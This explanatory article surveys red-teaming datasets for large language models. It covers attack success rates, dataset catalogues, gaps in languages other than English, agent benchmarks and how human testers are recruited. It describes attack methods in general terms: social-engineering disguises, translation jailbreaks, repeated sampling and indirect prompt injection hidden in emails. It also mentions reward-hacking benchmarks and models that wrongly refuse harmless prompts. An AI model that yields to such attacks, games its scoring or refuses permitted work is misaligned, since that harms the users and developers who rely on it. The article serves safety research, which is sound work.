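# The shortage of adequate red-teaming data for large language models

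## What red-teaming data are and what they are used for

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find and fix its flaws. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, testers look for inputs that get a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse, such as helping with a crime or giving away private information. Red-teaming data record what the tester wrote, usually with the model's response and a judgement of whether that response was harmful. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) draw on their interviews with 22 people who build or use such data to argue that the datasets determine in practice what counts as harm, since a harm that nobody wrote a prompt for may go unexamined.

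*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812 and in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American planners kept the colours in their Cold War simulations, and the National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s. Majumdar and colleagues object that AI red teams mostly probe a finished model, whereas the older exercise questioned a whole plan before anyone carried it out. Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), also wants to go beyond testing the model alone and imitate real attacks on complete products. Even tests of the model alone find many problems. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), human experts and attack algorithms can consistently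 draw harmful behaviour out of the most advanced systems.

*SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, counted 144 open datasets released between June 2018 and December 2024 for testing or improving the safety of language models. The count includes tests for social bias. Researchers still report a shortage despite this number, partly because "data" covers several different things. Many datasets hold only some parts of a record, and a set that works well for testing a model may be nearly useless for training one.

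### The parts of a record

Suppose an online shop has instructed its chatbot never to give out the staff discount code. A tester asks for the code outright, and the chatbot declines. The tester then claims to be a new cashier who needs the code before the shop opens, and the chatbot supplies it. The record of the second attempt has five parts, and the shop could have collected any one of them without the others.

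| Part | In the shop's record | How to collect it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | "Tell me the staff discount code" | A manager lists everything the chatbot must not do, before the chatbot exists |
| Adversarial wording | The story about the new cashier | Staff write down the stories that callers have tried on the telephone |
| Model response | The reply containing the code | An engineer sends a list of plain questions to the chatbot and saves the replies |
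| Harm category | Disclosure of confidential information | A lawyer draws up a harm taxonomy, the list of categories by which a dataset is organised |
| Judgement | Harmful: the code is genuine | A reviewer marks saved replies, whoever obtained them |

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) includes a real record from its public archive of jailbreaks, which are adversarial prompts that get past a model's safety training or filters. The record lists the goal, the category, the prompt, the response and a true-or-false verdict, along with the number of queries the attack made (30) and the number it needed to succeed (5).

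*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same parts in symbols. A harmful request *P* goes through a rewording τ, and the system *L*, running under settings φ, returns a response *R* = *L*(τ(*P*); φ). A judge *J*(*R*; *P*), which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, then returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The judge compares the response with the plain request *P*, not the reworded one. In the shop example, the judge checks only whether the reply reveals the code. If a dataset keeps the disguised prompt but not the plain request, later judges have to guess what the attacker wanted.

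Researchers can separate the request in an adversarial prompt from the tactics that disguise it, then recombine them. For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a team at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities used GPT-4 to do this separation on nearly 17,000 adversarial prompts from logs of real chatbot users. The team grouped the resulting 105,000 or so instances of tactics into 5,688 distinct clusters, then applied the tactics to new requests. Recombination takes little work, so the size of a dataset is a poor guide to its content. Putting 100 requests into 50 disguises and sending them all to 10 models produces 50,000 records, but these cover only 100 different things that anyone wanted to prevent.

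Labels need the same care because each describes a particular part of an exchange. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a running program. A model should explain the command rather than refuse, but both responses are harmless. *WildGuard* therefore uses separate labels for whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal.

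### Testing, training and screening

A test set can have the fewest parts of the three kinds of dataset. It needs harmful requests and some way of judging the responses, which the model under test supplies. It also needs harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Chao and colleagues pair each of their 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, they pair a request for help setting up a fraudulent charity with a request for a description of businesses that misused donations.

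The model must also not have been trained on the test items, or it may have learned to refuse those sentences and little else. This is hard to guarantee, because developers short of training material turn to public test sets. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) takes the harmful part of its training data from AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 requests, and three other public collections. Removing duplicates and anything that might appear in the paper's own evaluation left 1,844 prompts. This protects the paper's results, but someone who later tests the same model with AdvBench could still be using prompts it was trained on.

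Training a model to respond better requires more than a record of successful attacks, which shows only what the model should not have done. The usual method, fine-tuning, adjusts a model on pairs of prompts and desirable responses, so somebody has to supply those responses. The kind of response considered desirable has changed over time. Many safety datasets teach a flat refusal. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's researchers instead trained models based on whether the answer itself was safe, which allows partial help. In their controlled experiments, the new model was safer than a refusal-trained one on dual-use prompts (those with both legitimate and harmful uses), and its safe answers were more helpful. Old records that have a refusal as their only good answer are of limited use for this kind of training.

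Other training methods use comparisons. In Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), testers marked the more harmful of two responses at each step. The researchers trained a scoring model on those choices and used it to guide the chatbot's training.

Training data also need harmless prompts that resemble attacks, because a model trained only on attacks learns to refuse anything similar. WildJailbreak, the training set from *WildTeaming at Scale*, contains 262,000 prompts with responses, divided into four kinds. In the shop example, these would be a plain demand for the staff code, a plain question about student discounts, the cashier story, and an equally elaborate story that ends in a request for this week's advertised offers. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes 18 types of harmless prompt that sound dangerous, including figures of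 speech, historical questions and professional jargon.

How closely the harmless look-alikes match the harmful training data seems to matter more than how many there are. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), researchers built 248 harmless prompts around phrases that set off refusals in the harmful training data, and compared them with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a general-purpose dataset. The 248 prompts gave the better balance, with fewer mistaken refusals and continued protection against harmful requests. The study used small open models, so the exact trade-off may not carry over to the largest systems, but the result is evidence against measuring a shortage by the number of examples.

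The third use is to train a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs and outputs. Such a classifier needs both harmful and safe examples, but AdvBench, which was built for testing, contains only harmful requests. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) trained a filter on AdvBench's 520 requests and had to use ChatGPT to write an equal number of safe ones. A filter for outputs also needs examples of harmful responses, which chatbot developers try to prevent their models from producing. Rao and colleagues got theirs by instructing a range of models either to refuse or to comply with each prompt. Their training set has 48,783 prompts without responses and 37,976 with them, and the resulting classifier, placed in front of a model, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%. Developers with fewer resources reuse existing data. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) trained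 its screening tool using 13,000 of the attacks that Anthropic had released four years earlier as examples of harmful prompts.

Far more datasets exist for testing than for the other two uses. Röttger and colleagues found that 112 of the 144 datasets they reviewed served only for evaluation, while 6 consisted of good interactions made for training.

### Attack success rate and repeated attempts

Researchers usually sum up a test with the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced a harmful response. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found it in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed. Readers can't interpret the rate without knowing the prompts, the judge and the number of attempts.

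Some prompts labeled "harmful" in red-teaming data are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reread 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks, each supposedly a breach of a company's usage policy. Of the ten on political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A model that answers acceptable requests like these looks unsafe even though it is behaving as it should. The instructions given to the attacker also affect the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 22,500 automated attacks on five open models, varying only the instructions. Instructions with examples of harm were associated with higher success rates, and those with explicit definitions of harm with lower ones.

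The method used to judge replies can change the measured success rate further. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate a request into a less common language. The attacks succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but in 2.7% when a language model checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. Many replies had only translated the question back into English.

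The effect of repeated attempts follows from arithmetic. If each independent attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

A model that fails 1 attempt in 100 has a 9.6% chance of failing at least once in 10 attempts, and a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of failing at least once in 100. Only the number of attempts differs. Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar when they sent 50 undisguised requests to Llama 2, a small model from 2023. Under their stricter judge, no request succeeded on a single attempt, but half had succeeded at least once after 100 attempts each. When they read the replies informally themselves, they put that share at 42%.

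Some published comparisons have given one attack many more attempts than another. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their method, which varies the settings under which a model generates text, succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for an established attack. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method was allowed 392 responses per request and the established attack only one. With a 1% chance of success per response, at least one of 392 attempts would succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of jailbreaks to Llama 2 undisguised, 50 times each, with the randomness of the answers turned up. The success rate was 83%, compared with a reported 88% for the best jailbreak in the original comparison. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but much of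 the apparent success of clever attacks may come from repeated attempts.

The formula does not account for differences between requests. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of attempts on average. If the first has a 1% chance of failing on every request, 63% of requests will have got through after 100 attempts. If the second always fails on one request in a hundred and never on the rest, the figure stays at 1% regardless of the number of attempts. Using an average failure rate in the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the share of requests that get through. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows how uneven requests can be, using mistaken refusals of harmless prompts dressed up as jailbreaks. The model refused 17.5% of the time. If that chance had been the same for every prompt, about 1 prompt in 1,000 would have been refused four times in a row, but 9% were. *Statistical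 Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for such variation by modelling the chance of success across requests with a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1.

A dataset should therefore keep failed attempts as well as successful ones. An archive of successful jailbreaks shows that a weakness exists, but without the failures it is impossible to calculate how often the attack succeeds or how it would score with a different number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that such comparisons often cannot be repaired afterwards unless the experimenters logged their results in fine detail.

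### From chatbot conversations to benchmarks

Adversarial data for conversational systems are older than ChatGPT. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, published by Emily Dinan and colleagues in 2019, used human attacks to make the detection of offensive messages more robust. RealToxicityPrompts, released in 2020, contains 100,000 prompts taken from web text to measure how readily a model produces toxic language. The Bot Adversarial Dialogue dataset of 2021 contains about 5,000 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to get offensive replies from three chatbots, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Anthropic's 2022 dataset, described by Ganguli and colleagues, is several times larger, with 38,961 attacks by crowdworkers on models of up to 52 billion parameters. Some of these models already had safety training.

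Researchers released open safety datasets faster after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Röttger and colleagues count 9 up to the end of 2020, 16 in 2021, 17 in 2022, 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024. The datasets also changed in form. AdvBench, released in 2023, was a list of short requests, with no conversations, for use with attack algorithms. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, added standard procedures and a fixed judge so that different teams could compare their scores.

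## Which data exist and which are missing

Researchers who catalogue safety datasets describe an abundance of them, but those who need data for a particular purpose report a shortage. Röttger and colleagues are among those who describe an abundance, and Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, lists 195 safety benchmarks and argues that the field suffers from fragmentation rather than scarcity. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in the safety data available in Hausa or Swahili, two of Africa's most widely spoken languages.

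Both descriptions can be true because "shortage" has at least four meanings. Suppose the online shop with the secret staff code opens a Swahili phone line and wants to test the AI assistant that answers it.

- Too few items: the shop does not have this problem, since it can download hundreds of thousands of prompts.
- Too few of the needed kind: hardly any of those prompts are in Swahili, and hardly any are spoken.
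- No access: another retailer may have a year of suitable recorded calls and no reason to share them.
- Nothing recent: those calls may date from a time when assistants could only answer questions, whereas the new one can also issue refunds.

The argument that adequate data are short, despite all the datasets, rests on four premises:

1. Developers and testers need data that match the languages, formats and users of the system in question.
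2. Public datasets mostly contain something else.
3. Converting existing data, for example by translating them, does not produce what is missing.
4. The organisations that hold suitable data do not share them.

None of these premises concerns the total number of datasets, so a long list of datasets cannot refute the argument. A stronger objection would challenge the premise about conversion. If a machine could turn English prompts into good Swahili ones for a few dollars, the gap would be real but cheap to close.

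Good evidence supports the need for matching data. Onuoha and colleagues cite a test by Deng and colleagues in which a model from 2023 gave unsafe answers to about 83% of jailbreak attempts in Swahili. When Marx and Dunaiski repeated the work on newer models in 2026, attacks that translate a single message had largely stopped working, but attacks spread over a whole conversation still drew harmful responses 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and the language. A tester with only single-message attacks would have wrongly concluded that developers had solved the problem.

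### What the SafetyPrompts review counted

In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues posted online a list of the 44 datasets they already knew about and asked for additions on Twitter and Reddit, which brought in 51 more. They found another 49 by checking the references of every accompanying paper, then those of each further paper this turned up. They rejected keyword searches because these returned thousands of results and still missed relevant datasets that never use the word "safety". They expect to have missed some datasets, and their method could easily overlook work from small research communities because it favours datasets that other researchers cite or discuss online.

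The review by Röttger and colleagues covers only text datasets that anyone can download from GitHub or Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code, models and data. It defines safety broadly, so well under 144 of its 144 datasets are for red-teaming. Of the total, 33 measure social bias and 23 concern moral or social values. Just 13, all published since August 2023, are designed to defeat a model's safety training with elaborate prompts.

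The existing datasets range from 40 prompts to 21.5 million. The largest consists of multiple-choice questions that a program produced from answers to the World Values Survey. Other large datasets come from templates, such as HolisticBias, which inserts about 600 descriptions of people into 26 sentence patterns to yield about 460,000 test cases. The 42 datasets with 1,000 entries or fewer tend to test one narrow kind of behaviour with prompts that the researchers wrote themselves. English text therefore has no shortage of items by count alone.

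The evidence better supports the premise that public datasets mostly contain something else. They serve mostly for evaluation, and 113 of the 144 (78.5%) are only in English. Ten are only in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one single-language dataset each. One dataset covers 106 languages, but its test cases are automatic translations from English. The other 143 together cover 31 languages.

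Few of the datasets record how people actually talk to chatbots. About half are hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them. Language models, most often a version of GPT-3.5, entirely wrote 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023. Crowdworkers and online contest players, who at least converse with a model, supplied a much smaller share.

Many new datasets reuse old material. Of the 59 published in 2024, 34 (57.6%) contain samples from earlier datasets, and 10 of those consist entirely of such samples. In 2023, 10 of 43 reused any samples. Röttger and colleagues take the increase as a sign that the field is maturing, and shared prompts do make results easier to compare. But fewer datasets consisted wholly of new material in 2024 than in 2023 (25 against 33), although the total rose by 16. *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety* (Röttger, 2025), which describes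 the review's accompanying website entry by entry, includes examples of reuse. JailbreakBench took some of its 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. SG-Bench draws on AdvBench and three other collections, whose material was expanded to 1,442 prompts with templates and language models. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and SG-Bench together therefore contain fewer distinct requests than their totals suggest.

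### Newer catalogues

By 4 April 2025, Röttger's website listed 149 datasets, five more than the review. Of the three entries from 2025, two test for bias and the third, HarmEval, has 550 English prompts that a language model wrote from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. None of the three covers a new language or includes natural conversations.

In Solanke's catalogue, which runs into 2026, 165 of the 195 benchmarks (85%) are in English only, and 170 (87%) serve only for evaluation. In the SafetyPrompts review, each share was about 78%. The two lists have different inclusion rules, so the higher shares do not prove that the imbalance has grown, but there is no sign of improvement either.

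The catalogues differ on whether researchers are still producing more datasets each year. Solanke finds a peak of 57 benchmarks in 2023, an 18% fall in 2024 and a steeper one in 2025, whereas Röttger and colleagues count more in 2024 than in 2023. Dating may explain part of the difference. Röttger's website lists the prompts from Huang and colleagues' work on generation settings under February 2024, although that work came out in 2023. A few dozen such shifts would move the peak by a year. The claim that the field has stopped expanding remains unproven until somebody reconciles the lists.

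Solanke bases the case for fragmentation on differences in measurement. Benchmarks that report an attack success rate, for example, may count every jailbreak, count each attack strategy only once, or grade the severity of the response. A developer can't combine results from three such benchmarks into one conclusion. This is a real difficulty, but it affects people who have several datasets to choose from. Better definitions would not help someone who wants to test a model in Hausa and has no suitable prompts. Solanke's own figures on language suggest this kind of scarcity.

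Some public benchmarks also need repair before anyone can use them. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) assessed the code of 31 safety benchmarks and found that only 39% ran without modification and 16% had flawless installation guides. Solanke classes 137 of the 195 benchmarks' GitHub repositories as stale. Staleness is a less serious problem than broken code, since a list of prompts can still download correctly after years without updates.

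A dataset's age matters more when models have changed since it was made. Röttger and colleagues found that the open datasets developers used most often when announcing new models dated from 2020 to 2022, even though more than two thirds of the datasets in the review came out in 2023 or later. Some of the older datasets ask a model to finish a sentence, which is not how people use a chatbot. Developers used them out of habit, since newer ones existed. For the newest capabilities, there may be no better dataset available. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, and benchmarks for hacking skills are becoming too expensive to build because bigger tests use more computing power.

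### Data that companies keep private

Outsiders cannot inspect private datasets, but model releases show how often companies use them. Röttger and colleagues examined the top 50 entries on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, as of 25 July 2024. These entries came from 29 model releases, 13 of which reported no safety evaluation. Of the other 16, 11 used undisclosed proprietary data, and three of those (Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 2 and Microsoft's Phi 3) reported results only on such data. Together, the 29 releases used only 14 open safety datasets, six of them just once.

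So companies do have safety data that they don't share, but those data may not fill the gaps in the public supply. A private collection could be as heavily English and as artificial as the public ones. Companies with hundreds of millions of users see real misuse in many languages, so they plausibly hold suitable data, but the release documents do not prove it.

There are also good reasons to keep data private. *Fortress*, a paper by the data company Scale AI, describes a benchmark on weapons, political violence and financial crime for which experts wrote more than 1,010 adversarial prompts, each with a harmless counterpart. Scale AI published 500 and keeps a private set so that developers cannot train their models on the whole test. The private set also has commercial value, because Scale AI sells data and evaluations to AI developers. Laws can also keep data from being released. *ThaiSafetyBench*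 (2026) released 1,889 prompts after removing the category on the monarchy to comply with Thai regulations. Developers outside these organisations lack the withheld prompts in both cases, but a larger budget would solve the problem only for FORTRESS.

Private holdings matter partly because practitioners rely on data they can access. Ten of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed reported reusing existing datasets and benchmarks, so gaps in the public collections carry over into their work.

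### Languages other than English

Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed 43 studies published between June 2021 and June 2025. The datasets in these studies cover 111 languages, but unevenly. Chinese appears 22 times, French 19 and Italian 18, while Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog appear once each. Nearly 90% of the datasets include at least one language from the best-resourced group, which has plentiful text and strong commercial support. Fewer than 8% include a language with almost no digital text.

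Most of the datasets have between 1,000 and 100,000 entries, so their size is less of a problem than their content. Only 30% explicitly state that they include adversarial examples, and toxic language is the most frequently discussed concern. A dataset that measures how rude a model is in Italian doesn't test whether the model will help someone commit fraud in Italian. Most of the studies (86%) test models without trying to improve them.

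Many teams make non-English red-teaming datasets by machine-translating an English benchmark, sometimes with a human check of a small sample. Krasnodębska and colleagues report that this changes the meaning of prompts, introduces grammatical errors, and often yields harms that have little to do with life where the language is spoken. A model can also look safe simply because mistranslation made the attack unintelligible.

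Other teams pay for better multilingual data. For MultiJail, human translators put 315 English prompts into nine other languages. For Aya Red-teaming, native speakers wrote prompts in eight languages and marked whether each harm was global or specific to their culture. Röttger and colleagues recommend Aya as a model for future datasets. Culture-specific harms are the hardest to collect by other means, because even a perfect translation cannot add a harm that the English original never mentioned. For example, *ThaiSafetyBench* has a category for the monarchy, which an American team listing things that a chatbot must not do would have little reason to include.

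Labels such as "multilingual" and "native" need checking. Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French. They treated each language within a dataset as a separate entry with its own origin, size and reviewers, and filled in the same 31 fields for each. They warn that a collection advertised as having 14 languages and 20,000 examples may contain only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in a given language, checked by one person. They traced some text that publishers had described as native-authored to English originals. They also found that several supposedly separate datasets contained the same raw text, relabelled by different teams.

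The audit includes a 2026 project that translated policy material into Hausa and Swahili with the same software and the same checks. The Swahili version comfortably passed the project's own quality threshold, and the Hausa version failed it. Since the procedure was identical, carelessness about one language cannot explain the gap. Translation can therefore fall short for some languages, but a blanket claim that translated data are useless goes too far.

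Native authorship does not guarantee quality either. Onuoha and colleagues mention two benchmarks: TukaBench, where native speakers corrected translated Hausa text, and LSR, where the text was native but no independent native speaker reviewed it. TukaBench could well be the better test. Quality depends on whether a competent speaker has examined the items, and datasets for the least-resourced languages often don't report how far reviewers agreed. The audit covers only three languages, so its finding about missing categories may not hold for others, such as Vietnamese or Polish. Work on African languages is at an early stage. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (October 2026) still examines which of the continent's languages are prime candidates for future safety benchmarks.

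### Conversations and agents

Multi-turn data are not rare, but many of them are old. Anthropic's 38,961 attacks from 2022 are conversations with models that are now four years old, and the newer sets are much smaller. CoSafe, from 2024, has 1,400 items in which the meaning of a harmful question depends on earlier messages. Scale AI's MHJ, also from 2024, has 537 conversations in which human testers got past a model's defences. SafeDialBench, from 2025, has more than 4,000 dialogues in Chinese and English.

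Old conversations are also harder to reuse than old single prompts, because the tester's later messages depend on the model's replies. Suppose the tester posing as a cashier writes to the shop's chatbot, which replies "Which branch do you work at?", and the tester names one. If an engineer replays the tester's messages to a newer chatbot, that chatbot might ask for a staff number instead, and the recorded answer would make no sense. Stored conversations can still train a filter that looks for suspicious patterns, but a realistic test needs a person or a program that can respond to what the model says. The shortage is therefore partly one of tools and labour, which stored conversations cannot fix.

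Agents are models that carry out tasks by using tools such as email or a web browser. Testing them takes even more than a conversation, because the test has to supply the mailbox, web pages and tools, and then record what the agent did. AgentHarm, published in 2024 by researchers from Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, has 110 harmful tasks, or 440 with variations. AgentDojo, from the same year, has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests built around them. Many of these test indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an incoming email.

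Contests have produced attacks on a larger scale. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, 464 participants made more than 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models, and some succeeded against every model. However, the number of attempts is a poor measure of variety, since hundreds of people may have attacked the same few simulated mailboxes.

How a dataset records an agent's behaviour also limits what researchers can learn from it. The b3 benchmark takes moments from Gandalf: Agent Breaker, a game in which people try to trick agents, and grades only the model's next action. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* objects that the damage may come three steps later, through a different tool, or as a side effect of something else. The objection is sound, although Snyk is a security company with its own evaluation to promote. Grading one action takes less work and is easier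 to repeat than following the agent to the end, which requires a working environment.

Agent data can also leave other gaps unfilled. Kenya's AI safety institute contributed a Swahili part to an international test of whether agents could be drawn into fraud or leaking sensitive information. Onuoha and colleagues describe it as serious work with native reviewers, but it covers none of the six kinds of harm in their audit, such as hate speech and self-harm. A developer who reads that Swahili "has been tested" could easily assume that these harms were included.

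### Images, speech and vulnerable users

The SafetyPrompts review deliberately excluded image and audio datasets, so its counts don't measure how many of either exist. MM-SafetyBench, for example, has 5,040 text-image pairs, and AJailBench, from 2025, has 1,495 spoken attacks.

MM-SafetyBench and AJailBench both started as text. MM-SafetyBench used a language model to write harmful questions, then turned key phrases into pictures. AJailBench ran written jailbreaks through speech software. Converting text is quick, and it tests whether a model's safety training carries over from written words to other inputs. But like machine translation, it yields only harms that someone could already express in writing. The question "Where does she live?" becomes dangerous when it comes with a photograph of a stranger. On the telephone, a caller's sobbing or apparent age might change the right answer, and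 a synthetic voice reading out a jailbreak includes neither.

The last missing kind of data covers users who are not attacking the model. Röttger and colleagues point out that the growing interest in jailbreaks may match how skilled adversaries behave but does not capture the risk to vulnerable people with no malicious intent. A plain request for a 900-calorie diet plan, for example, may be harmless from one user and dangerous from another who has an eating disorder. The usual record does not describe the person asking, so it cannot capture this difference.

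SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plain prompts, partly covers the risks to vulnerable users, since its subjects include suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Safe-Child-LLM, from 2025, is about children and teenagers, but its 200 prompts come from existing red-teaming collections, including HarmBench. Prompts that adults wrote to get past a model's safeguards are a poor substitute for the questions of a lonely twelve-year-old. Real conversations would be better evidence, and Röttger and colleagues suggest drawing on WildChat and LMSYS, two large public collections of them. Even there, a researcher usually has to guess whether a user was vulnerable. Converting existing data may help less with this gap than with any other.

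### The releases of December 2026

On 1 December 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a collection of tools for assessing and reducing the risks of AI models, on GitHub. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that it combines a shared list of risks, tests for them, and further training aimed at the weaknesses the tests reveal. Microsoft worked on the list with NVIDIA, and other contributors include Cisco, Scale AI and Hugging Face. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has built the list into a safety index that uses both harmful and legitimate requests.

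Gray Swan (2026) announced its Frontier Hazard Tracker on the same day. The tracker publishes leading models' results on 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan developed 12 of them with NVIDIA for Model Risk Bench. These 12 cover cybersecurity, data protection, content safety, human-AI interaction and bias. The other five cover topics including indirect prompt injection, chemical and biological risks, and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task).

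Both companies stand to gain from the releases. NVIDIA sells the chips that models run on and publishes its own open-weight models, called Nemotron, so it profits if businesses come to trust downloadable models. It also expects to buy Hugging Face, which stores many of the public datasets, for $12.93 billion. Gray Swan sells testing. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it advertises private evaluations to AI developers and stresses that these are not adapted from public datasets. It has raised $40 million from investors and names Anthropic and OpenAI among the users of its platform. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control and follows a published policy on conflicts of interest.

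The first results give some reason to believe this. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL within 15 prompt-injection attempts 94.3% of the time, the worst result, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Gray Swan evidently did not favor NVIDIA, its partner. But models from its customers OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven best results on reward hacking. Their models may be better, or the companies may have had practice, since a developer that buys private tests from Gray Swan can fix the weaknesses they expose before the public test begins. Published scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

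The releases help most with agents, for which little public data existed and the need is growing. Even for agents, the datasets are small. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the reward-hacking benchmark has 25 scenarios, and it measures how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it. Model Risk Bench also includes work on further training, which most public safety datasets do not support. Developers who want a test from someone other than the model's maker now have more options.

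Gray Swan's announcement offers less for other gaps. It doesn't mention additional languages or speech, nor does it specifically address children or people in distress, although the benchmarks on human-AI interaction might touch on them. Access improves only partly. Anyone may reuse Gray Swan's results with attribution, which helps a business choose between models, but no one can train a filter on a score such as 94.3%.

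## Collecting adversarial data from people

An organisation that cannot find suitable data can get people to produce some. The online shop with the Swahili phone line could pay testers by the hour or by the conversation, ask a fraud specialist to examine the assistant, offer a prize to whoever extracts the staff code, or record what ordinary callers say. These methods attract different people, and their reasons for taking part affect what the data contains.

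### Hired testers

For Anthropic's 2022 dataset, Ganguli and colleagues hired 324 testers in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. They asked the testers to make an AI assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", warned them that they might see upsetting material, and let each tester decide what counted as harmful.

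Before each conversation, the tester wrote a short plan. The tester then exchanged about four messages with the assistant, picking the more harmful of two replies each time, and rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Testers did not know which of several models they were talking to, or whether it had any safety training.

Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, so each conversation took about six minutes at most, and they could earn at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time. The Upwork testers earned $20 an hour.

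Paying workers a fixed price per conversation rewards speed. Some workers repeatedly made the same request for an insulting word, changing only the group it targeted and the word's first letter. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the dataset mostly reflects the habits of far fewer testers than took part.

To check the testers' ratings, reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 conversations. Agreement on how well an attack had worked was low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

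The reviewers also labelled the attacks by topic. Discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and non-violent misconduct such as lying were more common than self-harm, terrorism and child abuse. Ganguli and colleagues found no attempts to get malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on Python. This may be partly because the instructions asked for offensive remarks and did not mention code. The researchers had kept the instructions open-ended to encourage creativity.

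Anthropic staff who tested the same models informally found successful role-play attacks that the released dataset lacks. Employees and full-time red teamers can spend days learning a system's weaknesses, which someone paid for a six-minute conversation has no reason to do.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses 4,202 requests from the dataset but keeps only the first message of each conversation. This leaves out everything testers wrote in response to the model.

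### Subject experts

Judging some answers takes specialist knowledge. A few of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked the model for instructions on making explosives or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether those workers could tell a correct answer from nonsense.

Developers now give specialists access to a model before releasing it. The specialists try to get help that would matter to a real attacker and assess whether the answers would have worked. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested the model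 separately, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research was low.

Experts test a model mainly to judge that model, but their prompts can also be used to test later ones. OpenAI runs regression tests to check that a new model resists the jailbreaks that testers found in earlier rounds. These tests contain only known attacks, so OpenAI also used automated tools to look for new attacks on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

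Expert time is scarce and expensive. Few people know enough about pathogens or industrial control systems to do the work, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that testing before a release is sometimes rushed.

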